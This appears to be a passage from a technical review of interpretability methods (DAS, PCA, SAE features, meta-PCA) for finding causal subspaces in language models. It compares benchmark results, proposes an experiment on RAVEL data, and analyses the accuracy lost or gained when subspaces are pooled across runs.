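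The benchmarks select components differently, so the PCA and SAE rows each cover more than one method. CausalGym and AxBench use only the first principal component. RAVEL trains a classifier to recognise the attribute from the components and keeps those with large weights, without using the effect of a swap. PCA with this selection scored no better than the whole activation. In AxBench, using labelled texts to choose the SAE entry raised its detection score from 0.695 to 0.917 but lowered its steering score from 0.165 to 0.157. Selecting components with labels alone may therefore work less well than selecting them with access to the output, but no benchmark tests both on the same model and task.

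### Later scores on MIB

*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports two variants of DAS from one team. Both add a nonlinear step where they combine the base and source features, and one also adds a small neural network. *From Directions to Regions* (2026) instead divides activation space into clusters, each with its own mean and a few directions of variation, and trains a mask over all these means and directions. The table gives accuracy at the best layer of Llama-3.1-8B.

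| Variable | PCA with mask | SAE with mask | Clusters with mask | DAS | DAS with added network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| City's continent | 74 | 72 | 82 | 83 | 89 |
| City's language | 57 | 57 | 67 | 70 | 79 |
| City's country | 54 | 57 | 63 | 64 | 78 |
| Position of the correct answer | 74 | 65 | 71 | 91 | 94 |

The variants of DAS gained most on the city attributes, where half of the test prompts require the answer to stay the same. A larger effect alone would not improve results on those prompts. However, the simpler variant did no better than DAS at finding the carry in addition. Arad and colleagues also ask for more controls, because a nonlinear method may itself learn the variable. They write that the added network is used only during training. If the test swap is linear, the network cannot compute the answer during the test, but it may still have led the search to a subspace that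 the model doesn't normally use.

The clusters nearly matched DAS on the city attributes, even though outputs weren't used to form them. In Gemma-2-2B, keeping only the clusters' means gave almost the same accuracy on cities but cut accuracy on the answer position from 80% to 39%. A city's continent seems to depend mainly on which region the activation is in, while the answer position depends on variation within a region. When runs are pooled, a method that allows different directions in different regions could also accommodate runs that place a feature differently. But *From Directions to Regions* formed the clusters from activations, not from runs, and did not test this. It also scored the clusters on MIB's validation data and copied the other methods' scores from MIB, so differences of one or two points mean little.

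### CausalGym's scores relative to the whole activation

Tanyel and Ayvaz divided CausalGym's published scores by those of whole-state patching, which Arora and colleagues had included as a baseline. The median ratio for DAS was between 2.1 and 3.1 at each of the nine model sizes. DAS scored higher than whole-state patching in 251 of 261 combinations of task and size, while the other six methods together did so in 112 of 1,740.

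Tanyel and Ayvaz also found that the released code mistakenly swapped the token positions of the base and source inputs. The swap is harmless when both sentences have the same number of tokens up to the patched word, but on 19 of the 29 tasks it made some interventions read the wrong token. They corrected the code and repeated those 19 tasks on the five smallest models. The table shows how the median ratio to whole-state patching varied across model sizes.

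| Method | Published, 29 tasks | Corrected, 19 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| DAS | 2.1–3.1 | 1.9–3.7 |
| Linear probe | 0.85–0.98 | 0.96–1.00 |
| Difference of means | 0.65–0.87 | 0.96–0.98 |
| PCA and k-means | 0.41–0.57 | 0.12–0.36 |

After the correction, the difference of means and the probe recover almost exactly what the whole activation transmits, although neither uses the network's output. The error does not explain the weak results of PCA and k-means. On these tasks, labels are evidently enough to find a direction with the right size of effect, and the most variable direction is usually the wrong one.

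Tanyel and Ayvaz rebuilt all 29 tasks in six small models and compared DAS with G*, a stricter reference for the whole activation's effect that allows for a site's effect in combination with another part of the sentence. In each model, DAS's total excess over G* at its best sites was 1.02 to 1.08 times its lead over whole-state patching, so the excess accounts for the entire lead. In the published selectivity scores, the typical ratio of DAS to whole-state patching was above 1 only in the two smallest models.

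In one task, the extra effect arises at the sentence's first word. "No athlete that loved the ministers has landed" can continue with "any", but if "The" replaces "No", it should continue with "some". Arora and colleagues used DAS to trace this difference through Pythia-1b and concluded that the information moves from the first word to "that", then to "has" and finally to "landed". Whole-state patching confirms this path. But between layers 6 and 8, DAS still had 1.1 to 1.4 times the total effect at the first word, while whole-state patching had at most 0.06 times. Fixing the attention weights removed at least 97% of DAS's effect there. DAS therefore found the right path, but also an effect at a word that the network had largely stopped using.

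A score slightly above the whole activation's can also be noise. In an earlier experiment on Pythia-1.4b, a DAS direction for sentiment scored 109.8% when patched at every position of a layer, where patching the whole activation scores exactly 100%. Tanyel and Ayvaz repeated the experiment and got 114.7%, but their 95% interval, 85.0% to 137.4%, includes 100%.

It is unclear how much of DAS's lead on RAVEL and MIB is a similar excess. An excess can raise accuracy wherever whole-state patching gets some answers wrong. DAS had significantly more effect than patching the whole activation at 16,489 sites inside small models, and its accuracy was also significantly higher at 8,800 of them. The whole-state scores in RAVEL and MIB are not a suitable reference for measuring this excess, because they also count the attributes that should have stayed the same.

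### The missing comparison

None of these benchmarks, including the later additions to MIB, compares meta-PCA, DAS, SAE features and a separate subspace for each run on the same set of runs that place a feature differently. RAVEL comes closest, since it tests each subspace on prompt templates left out of training. But it does not train a subspace for each template, so a low score could mean that the feature's location differs between templates or that no subspace would have worked even for one of them.

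RAVEL's data could support the missing comparison. Its questions about cities use 150 templates and cover six attributes. Public sparse autoencoders also exist for Llama-3.1-8B, one of the models in MIB. The experiment could work as follows for the continent attribute.

1. Choose twelve templates that place the feature differently. The wording before the city must differ, because text after the city cannot change the activation at the city's name. A direction from one template should work there but recover much less in others. As a control, also form twelve groups of cities within a single template, where the directions should differ only through noise.
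2. For each template, measure G, the effect of patching the whole activation at the city's name, on prompts that ask for the continent. Every attribute of the city changes in this swap, but the answer depends only on the continent, so G is a valid reference.
3. Train a separate subspace of rank k for each template, with G as the target, and test it on new cities. Its effect is the per-run ceiling, an estimate of how much a subspace of that rank can recover when it serves only one template.
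4. Set three templates aside and build pooled subspaces of the same rank from the other nine. The methods are DAS trained on all nine, meta-PCA on the nine separate subspaces, meta-PCA on the nine differences of means, PCA on all activations, and the span of k SAE entries selected with a mask. Every method gets the same training cities, and random subspaces of rank k serve as a baseline.
5. Swap each pooled subspace in the three remaining templates, again on new cities, and divide its effect by the per-run ceiling. Repeat until every template has been left out once.
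6. Make the same swaps on prompts that ask for the language or another attribute, and measure how far those answers move relative to whole-state patching.

The ceiling helps distinguish a failure of pooling from a failure of the site or the method. If a template's own subspace recovers 90% of G and the pooled subspace recovers 72%, pooling retains 80% of the ceiling. If the template's own subspace recovers only 10%, a low pooled score doesn't show that pooling failed. Using squared error with G as the target also keeps the ceiling from rising far above G. A ceiling that high would make every pooled subspace look worse than it is.

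For a fair comparison, the experiment should run meta-PCA on differences of means as well as on DAS subspaces, because the DAS version keeps any in-between directions that the separate searches found. It should also report results both for swapping the span of the SAE entries and for swapping their strengths, as MIB does. These swaps differ because SAE entries are not perpendicular.

The comparison should cover several ranks, such as 1, 2, 4 and 8, and report the result for each template as well as the average. A pooled subspace that recovers 100% in two templates and 10% in the third has the same average as one that recovers 70% in all three, but only the second works across the runs. Confidence intervals should come from resampling templates, since testing thousands of cities in one template gives little evidence of how a subspace will perform in another.

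## What is lost when runs are pooled

A pooled subspace usually recovers less in each run than a subspace of the same rank trained for that run alone. Part of this loss is unavoidable, and one can calculate that part to first order from the runs' effect matrices M without training anything.

### The pooling inequality

Let Mᵢ be the effect matrix of run i, so that swapping along a direction d has the mean effect dᵀMᵢd in that run. Averaged over m runs, the effect is dᵀM̄d, where M̄ = (M₁ + … + Mₘ)/m. The best shared direction is therefore the top eigenvector u of M̄, and its effect is

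λ₁(M̄) = (1/m) Σᵢ uᵀMᵢu ≤ (1/m) Σᵢ λ₁(Mᵢ).

The inequality holds because u cannot have a larger effect in run i than that run's best direction. The two sides are equal only if u is a best direction in every run, and their difference is the effect lost by pooling at rank 1. The same argument works for rank k, with the sum of the k largest eigenvalues in place of λ₁. At full rank nothing is lost, because swapping the whole space patches the whole state in every run.

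If the gradient and the activation change in run i both equal dᵢ, where the dᵢ are again the three directions at 0, 60 and 120 degrees, then M̄ is the average projector from meta-PCA. Each run's own direction recovers 1, and so does the shared plane, but the best single shared direction recovers only ½ on average. The loss in each run depends on the direction chosen. For example, a direction at 30 degrees recovers ¾, ¾ and 0 in the three runs. No single direction recovers more than ¼ in its worst run.

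Pooling loses little when the runs nearly agree. If the directions from m runs have pairwise cosine ρ, the best shared direction recovers a fraction (1 + (m − 1)ρ)/m. With ρ = 0.9, five runs lose 8% by sharing a direction, and the loss never exceeds 10% however many runs are pooled. With ρ = 0.3, five runs lose 56%.

Some of the calculated loss from pooling can be harmless, because patching a run's own best direction may have more effect than patching the whole activation. In the earlier example, the two runs' inputs differ along different coordinates, and the output is the sum of both coordinates. Patching each run's own best direction has an effect of 1.207, while patching either the best shared direction or the whole activation has an effect of 1. The loss of 0.207 is therefore only the amount by which each run's own best direction exceeds the effect of patching the whole activation.

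*The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (Vicidomini, 2026) measures a related loss when reading a feature. It compares a single truth direction in Qwen2.5-1.5B, computed from pairs such as "The Sun is a star" and "The Sun is a planet", with a linear probe, which can combine many directions. The probe's AUROC was higher by 0.051 on common facts, by 0.062 on a set of more obscure facts, and by 0.203 on a mixture of that set with TruthfulQA. Vicidomini concludes that the truth direction varies with the kind of statement. However, the comparison doesn't test TruthfulQA alone, and a single direction may work poorly there even without mixing.

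### The price of a larger subspace

Swapping the whole plane avoids the loss in the three-direction example, but it also transfers anything else the plane contains. Suppose that in the run at 0 degrees, the first axis carries grammatical number and the second carries tense. Each has its own output measure, such as the log odds of "are" over "is" for number and "was" over "is" for tense. If each variable changes its coordinate by 1 and each output depends only on its own coordinate, the swaps have the following effects.

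| Part swapped | Effect on number / tense when only number differs | Effect on number / tense when only tense differs |
|---|---|---|
| The run's own direction | 1 / 0 | 0 / 0 |
| A shared direction at 60 degrees | 0.25 / 0.43 | 0.43 / 0.75 |
| The plane | 1 / 0 | 0 / 1 |

A swap is specific if it leaves the second variable at its base value. Using pairs that differ in the second variable, let e₂ be the effect of the swap on that variable's output and G₂ the effect of whole-state patching. Then

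specificity = 1 − |e₂/G₂|.

This is 1 for the run's own direction, 0.25 for the shared direction and 0 for the plane. Pairs that differ only in number would not reveal the plane's problem, because the source has no different tense to transfer. They are still worth testing because they show that the shared direction changes the tense even when both inputs have the same one. A full test therefore holds the second variable fixed in some pairs and the target variable fixed in others.

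Specificity should be measured in each run separately. If the plane carries tense in only one of three runs, its specificity is 0 in that run but averages 0.67 across all three. To first order, adding a perpendicular axis q to the subspace adds qᵀMq to the effect on the target and qᵀNq to the effect on the second variable, where M and N are the effect matrices for the target and the second variable. The best rank depends on both quantities.

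*How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?* (Canby, Davies and colleagues, 2024) measured this trade-off in BERT, using sentences in which a masked verb follows a phrase such as "the boy with the keys". The target was the grammatical number of the subject ("boy"), and the second variable was the grammatical number of the noun just before the verb ("keys"). After each intervention, separately trained probes read both variables from the activation. Completeness is how closely the target's probe agrees with the intended value. If an intervention should make the subject plural and the probe then gives plural a probability of 0.8, completeness is 0.8. Selectivity is 1 minus the ratio of the change in the other probe's probabilities to the largest change possible. If the probability that "keys" is plural falls from 0.9 to 0.6, selectivity is 1 − 0.3/0.9 = 0.67.

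Interventions of higher rank were more complete but less selective, and no method scored well on both measures throughout the network. Canby and colleagues combine the two scores with a harmonic mean, so an intervention that changes nothing scores 0 despite its perfect selectivity. Probes measure what is readable, not what the network uses, so an intervention can look unselective without affecting the output.

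Side effects on the output also grow with rank. In *A Low-Rank Subspace Analysis of LLM Interventions*, Sharma, Schroeder de Witt and colleagues (2026) found subspaces for several categories of requests that models refuse, such as those for harmful or copyrighted material. They used rank 2 because larger subspaces had more effect on the other categories. All the categories lead to the same decision, whether to refuse or comply, so even a subspace that carried only that decision would have some effect on the other categories.

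### Opposite signs

A network can represent a feature in partly opposite directions in two runs, so averaging the directions removes much of the feature. Vicidomini computed one truth direction from affirmative statements and another from negated ones, and the cosine between them was −0.415. On new affirmative statements, the affirmative direction ranked a true statement above a false one 98.1% of the time. On negated statements, it did so only 7.9% of the time.

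The sum of the two directions worked much better, with 95.4% on negated statements, but it is still a weak direction for a swap. If the two directions have the same length, each has a cosine of 0.54 with their sum, so swapping along the sum should move a truth coordinate only 29% of the way.

Meta-PCA ignores signs and would choose a different axis. For two directions with a cosine of −0.415, the average projector has an eigenvalue of 0.71 for their difference and 0.29 for their sum, so Meta-PCA would choose the difference. When Vicidomini applied singular value decomposition to a mixture of affirmative and negated pairs, the leading direction was also closer to the difference, with a cosine of 0.959, than to the sum, with a cosine of 0.157.

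Swapping along the difference direction between two affirmative statements, or between two negated ones, should move the truth coordinate 71% of the way, but swapping from an affirmative statement into a negated one would tend to reverse the truth value. Adding this direction as a steering vector would push affirmative statements toward true and negated ones toward false. Meta-PCA at rank 2 keeps both axes, though swaps between the two kinds of statement would still need a map between their coordinates.

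### Outvoted runs

Suppose a share p of the runs uses one direction and the rest use a perpendicular one, with the same effect in each run. M̄ then has the eigenvalues p and 1 − p. If p is below ½, the best shared direction is the one most runs use. It recovers nothing in the other runs, whether they make up 1% or 49% of the total.

The loss function can change this outcome. With squared error and G as the target, the best direction recovers a fraction 1 − p of the effect in the majority and p in the minority. For a minority of 20%, it recovers 80% and 20%. The average is then 68%, compared with 80% for the majority's direction. Squared error therefore lowers the average effect but keeps part of the minority's effect, which is lost when runs are pooled to maximize the average.

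A steering vector averaged over many examples can fail on many inputs. Braun (2026), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, averaged 250 activation differences for each of 36 behaviours in Llama 2-7B-Chat. Adding the vectors moved 29 to 43% of samples in the wrong direction. This happened less often for behaviours whose individual differences pointed in similar directions, so part of the problem seems to be that the average represents many of its examples poorly. *Probabilistic Concept-Aware Steering for Trustworthy LLM Inference* (2026) reports that steering vectors at ordinary strengths failed on about a quarter of prompts. Much stronger steering moved nearly all of these prompts, but often made the text incoherent or off-topic.

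A larger subspace leaves room for a minority of runs, as an experiment on circuits illustrates. A circuit is a set of a network's components and connections that can reproduce a behaviour when everything else is disabled. In *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, Rai, Geva and Yao (2026) estimated each connection's importance on every prompt, averaged these scores and kept the top 5% of connections. They mixed prompts from two tasks in GPT-2, indirect object identification (the name task) and continuing a repeated list. When the data contained only lists, the circuit did worse on the name task than no circuit at all. When name prompts made up 30% of the data, it reached 88% of the score of a circuit built for the name task alone, and at 40% it matched that circuit's score.

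### Two mechanisms in one result

A pooled result can also work well in every run by combining separate mechanisms. Rai and colleagues found this in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct when they mixed addition problems with entity binding tasks, such as recalling which object is in box D. They scored each circuit by the fraction of the full network's logit difference that it reproduces.

| Prompts used to find the circuit | Score on addition | Score on entity binding |
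|---|---|---|
| Addition only | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Entity binding only | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Half of each | 0.92 | 0.70 |

The mixed circuit's scores do not show that it covers two tasks, or that each task's own circuit is nearly useless for the other task. Of its connections, 28% were in both single-task circuits, 15% only in the addition circuit, 55% only in the entity-binding circuit and 2% in neither. With a cruder estimate of importance, mixing did not have this effect in two of nine cases.

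The same problem can arise within one task. Rai and colleagues compared 136 pairs of variants, such as active and passive sentences or prompts that ask for the first and the eighth object in a list. Circuits transferred in both directions in 43 pairs, in one direction in 86 and in neither direction in 7. A one-way transfer may mean that one mechanism contains the other, so only the seven pairs with no transfer clearly indicate different mechanisms.

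With subspaces, the merged mechanisms may look like a single variable. Sasaki, Kamoda and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics*, asked models which of two quantities is larger, for example 110 cm or 1.2 m. A model might convert both to a common scale, or it could separately weigh which number is larger and which unit is larger. In the example, the number favours 110 cm and the unit favours 1.2 m.

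The two hypotheses usually predict the same answer when the quantities are far apart, so Sasaki and colleagues also examined pairs that were close in size. For close pairs of metric lengths in Qwen3-4B-Base, the true difference on a common scale explained 2% of the variation in the model's preference, while the signs of the two cues explained 76%. DAS subspaces for the number difference and the unit difference also had a higher IIA than subspaces for two converted quantities at every layer reported. A search that pooled mostly far-apart pairs could find a "larger quantity" subspace that works on them but fails on close pairs.

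Sometimes the second mechanism appears as a class of inputs on which training fails. *In-Context Algebra* (2025) used subspaces of 2 to 32 dimensions to test whether a model reaches an answer by ruling out symbols. The subspaces did not capture the model's predictions on sequences involving the identity element, which leaves other elements unchanged. The paper suggests that the model solves those sequences in another way.

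### Features with many values

Pooling can flatten a feature whose values do not lie on a line. Suppose the seven days of the week are evenly spaced on a circle and we swap only along the axis through Monday. Tuesday and Sunday then have the same coordinate, as do Wednesday and Saturday, and Thursday and Friday. Swapping from Sunday into Tuesday changes nothing, but swapping from Thursday into Monday has a large effect. On average, one axis accounts for half of the squared distance between two days.

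Swapping both coordinates of the plane puts the activation exactly at the source day. Averaging the activations of all seven days does not help, because it gives the centre of the circle, which represents no day. A test on only two days cannot detect the problem, since a single direction always connects two points.

Braun suggests that steering is unreliable when a straight line fits the behaviour poorly. Low agreement between activation differences is consistent with this, but separate mechanisms or noise would also produce it. Testing swaps between all pairs of values would help distinguish these explanations.

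### Different coordinates in one subspace

Two runs can share a subspace exactly and still use it differently. Suppose run A stores grammatical number on the first axis of a plane and tense on the second, while run B does the reverse. The principal angles between the runs' subspaces are 0, both nonzero eigenvalues of the average projector are 1, and swapping the whole plane works within each run. But a swap from A into B would put a number value where B stores tense.

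Attention heads are an example of this kind of sharing. Where a head attends depends on what it reads from a fixed subspace of the activations, which has at most 64 dimensions in GPT-2 small. In *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026) split what each head reads into single directions and found a small set whose removal makes the head stop attending to a particular token. When they tested indirect object identification in four languages, the same heads recurred, but the directions those heads used were often specific to one language. More closely related languages had more similar circuits.

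A pooled subspace for one of these heads could therefore contain what the head uses for every language without showing how the coordinates in one language correspond to those in another. Swapping between runs would reveal the mismatch. If the swap works only after fitting a rotation, as in Xu and colleagues' transfer between demonstration sets, the runs share a subspace but use different coordinates within it.

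### Mapping which inputs are interchangeable

An average score does not show which of these losses has occurred. *Bucketing the Good Apples* replaces the score with a graph that links two inputs when a swap between them works.

1. Keep only the inputs that the network answers correctly, and choose a subspace or a whole activation to test.
2. Swap it between every pair of inputs in both directions. Connect two inputs if both swaps produce the predicted output.
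3. Search for a large group in which at least 98% of the pairs are connected. Start from each of the ten inputs with the most connections, repeatedly add the input that keeps the group most densely connected, and keep the largest group found.
4. Remove this group and search the remaining inputs for another.
5. Train a classifier to predict an input's group, to check whether the division holds for new inputs.

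Finding the largest fully connected group is computationally hard, so the search is approximate. Testing all pairs also takes a lot of compute, since 512 inputs require 261,632 swaps.

The researchers first tried the method on a GPT-2 network they had trained to compute (A and B) or C. A DAS direction for the final answer had an IIA of about 0.78 at an early site. The graph split the inputs by whether "A and B" is true. When it is false, the answer equals C, so a direction that carries only C appears to carry the answer. Repeating the procedure on "A and B" then separated out A.

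One experiment tested whether Gemma-2-2B-Instruct retrieves an item by its position. Each prompt listed ten statements such as "John fills a cup with beer" and asked about one of them. Patching the whole activation at the last token in layer 15 connected only 24% of prompt pairs. One of the two groups consisted mainly of questions about the first three statements and the last, and the other of questions about the middle six. When a classifier assigned new inputs to groups by position, interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) within the groups was 90%. A classifier based on sparse autoencoder features raised this to 98%.

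The final test used a subspace for a city's language in Llama-3.1-8B, trained to leave the city's other attributes unchanged. IIA on new pairs was only 14.3%, and about 10% of pairs were connected in the graph. One group of English-speaking cities and one of Spanish-speaking cities each had an IIA of about 98%, but swaps among the remaining cities mostly failed. The researchers conclude that the subspace had reduced a variable with many values to a few coarse groups.

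Those two high scores need a control. Swapping between two English-speaking cities should leave the answer as "English", so a subspace with no effect would also succeed. The same applies in the logic task when "A and B" is true, because the answer is always true in that case. A second graph built with a random subspace of the same rank would show how much of a group's success is trivial, as would counting only swaps that should change the output.

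One can find where pooling fails by building the graph from all the runs' inputs with the pooled subspace. Groups of inputs that match the runs suggest that those runs use different mechanisms or coordinates, while groups that mix inputs from several runs suggest another cause, such as the position of a word. A poor subspace can also disconnect inputs, so it helps to repeat the test with a subspace trained for each group.

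Rai and colleagues group inputs before pooling, without testing every pair. They cluster the prompts by which connections matter for each one, then find a circuit for each cluster. The clusters largely separated the variants in all seven pairs whose circuits did not transfer in either direction. In four of those pairs, different circuits clearly covered different variants. Random groups also showed some boundary between the variants in two of the seven. Where circuits transferred in at least one direction, clustering was not consistently better than random grouping.

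### When pooling helps

Despite these losses, a pooled direction can be better for a run than the run's own estimate. Let b be the average squared difference between a run's true direction and the mean of all runs, relative to the squared length of that mean, and let c/n be the squared error from estimating the direction with n examples. A run's own estimate has the error c/n. Averaging m runs gives an error of

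b(1 − 1/m) + c/(nm)

for each run. This is smaller than c/n whenever b is smaller than c/n, regardless of the number of runs. Pooling therefore helps as long as the runs' true directions differ by less than the noise in one estimate.

For the concept directions that Scherbakov and colleagues studied, c was about 10. If the true directions in two runs have a cosine of 0.9, b is about 0.11, so pooling helps when each run has fewer than about 90 examples. At a cosine of 0.98, the limit is about 490. Above the limit, separate directions are more accurate.

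Braun's vectors show how much data this can take. For most behaviours, a vector computed from 150 examples had a cosine above 0.95 with one computed from 500. The 150 examples were drawn from the same 500, so this overstates the agreement between independent runs. For a behaviour with a cosine of exactly 0.95, the noise formula predicts a cosine of about 0.86 between vectors from two separate samples of 150.

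Pooling can also find what related examples have in common. In *Shared Semantics, Divergent Mechanisms*, Cho, Roh and Kim (2026) sampled 500 answers to each question from Qwen3-8B and clustered them by both meaning and the internal features that contributed to them. They then strengthened or weakened the features of the answer nearest each cluster's centre. The correlation between intervention strength and the change in the cluster's logits was 0.21 to 0.39, compared with 0.12 to 0.23 for a random answer from the same cluster. When answers were clustered by meaning alone, the correlation was between −0.13 and 0.05. Knowing what a group has in common thus helped, provided its members also used similar mechanisms.

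A pooled subspace also makes a prediction about runs that were not used to find it, which a separate subspace for each run does not. Testing that prediction on more new runs makes the test stronger. If the subspace works in three randomly chosen new templates, the 95% upper limit on its failure rate across templates is still 63%. If it works in all of twenty, the limit is 14%.
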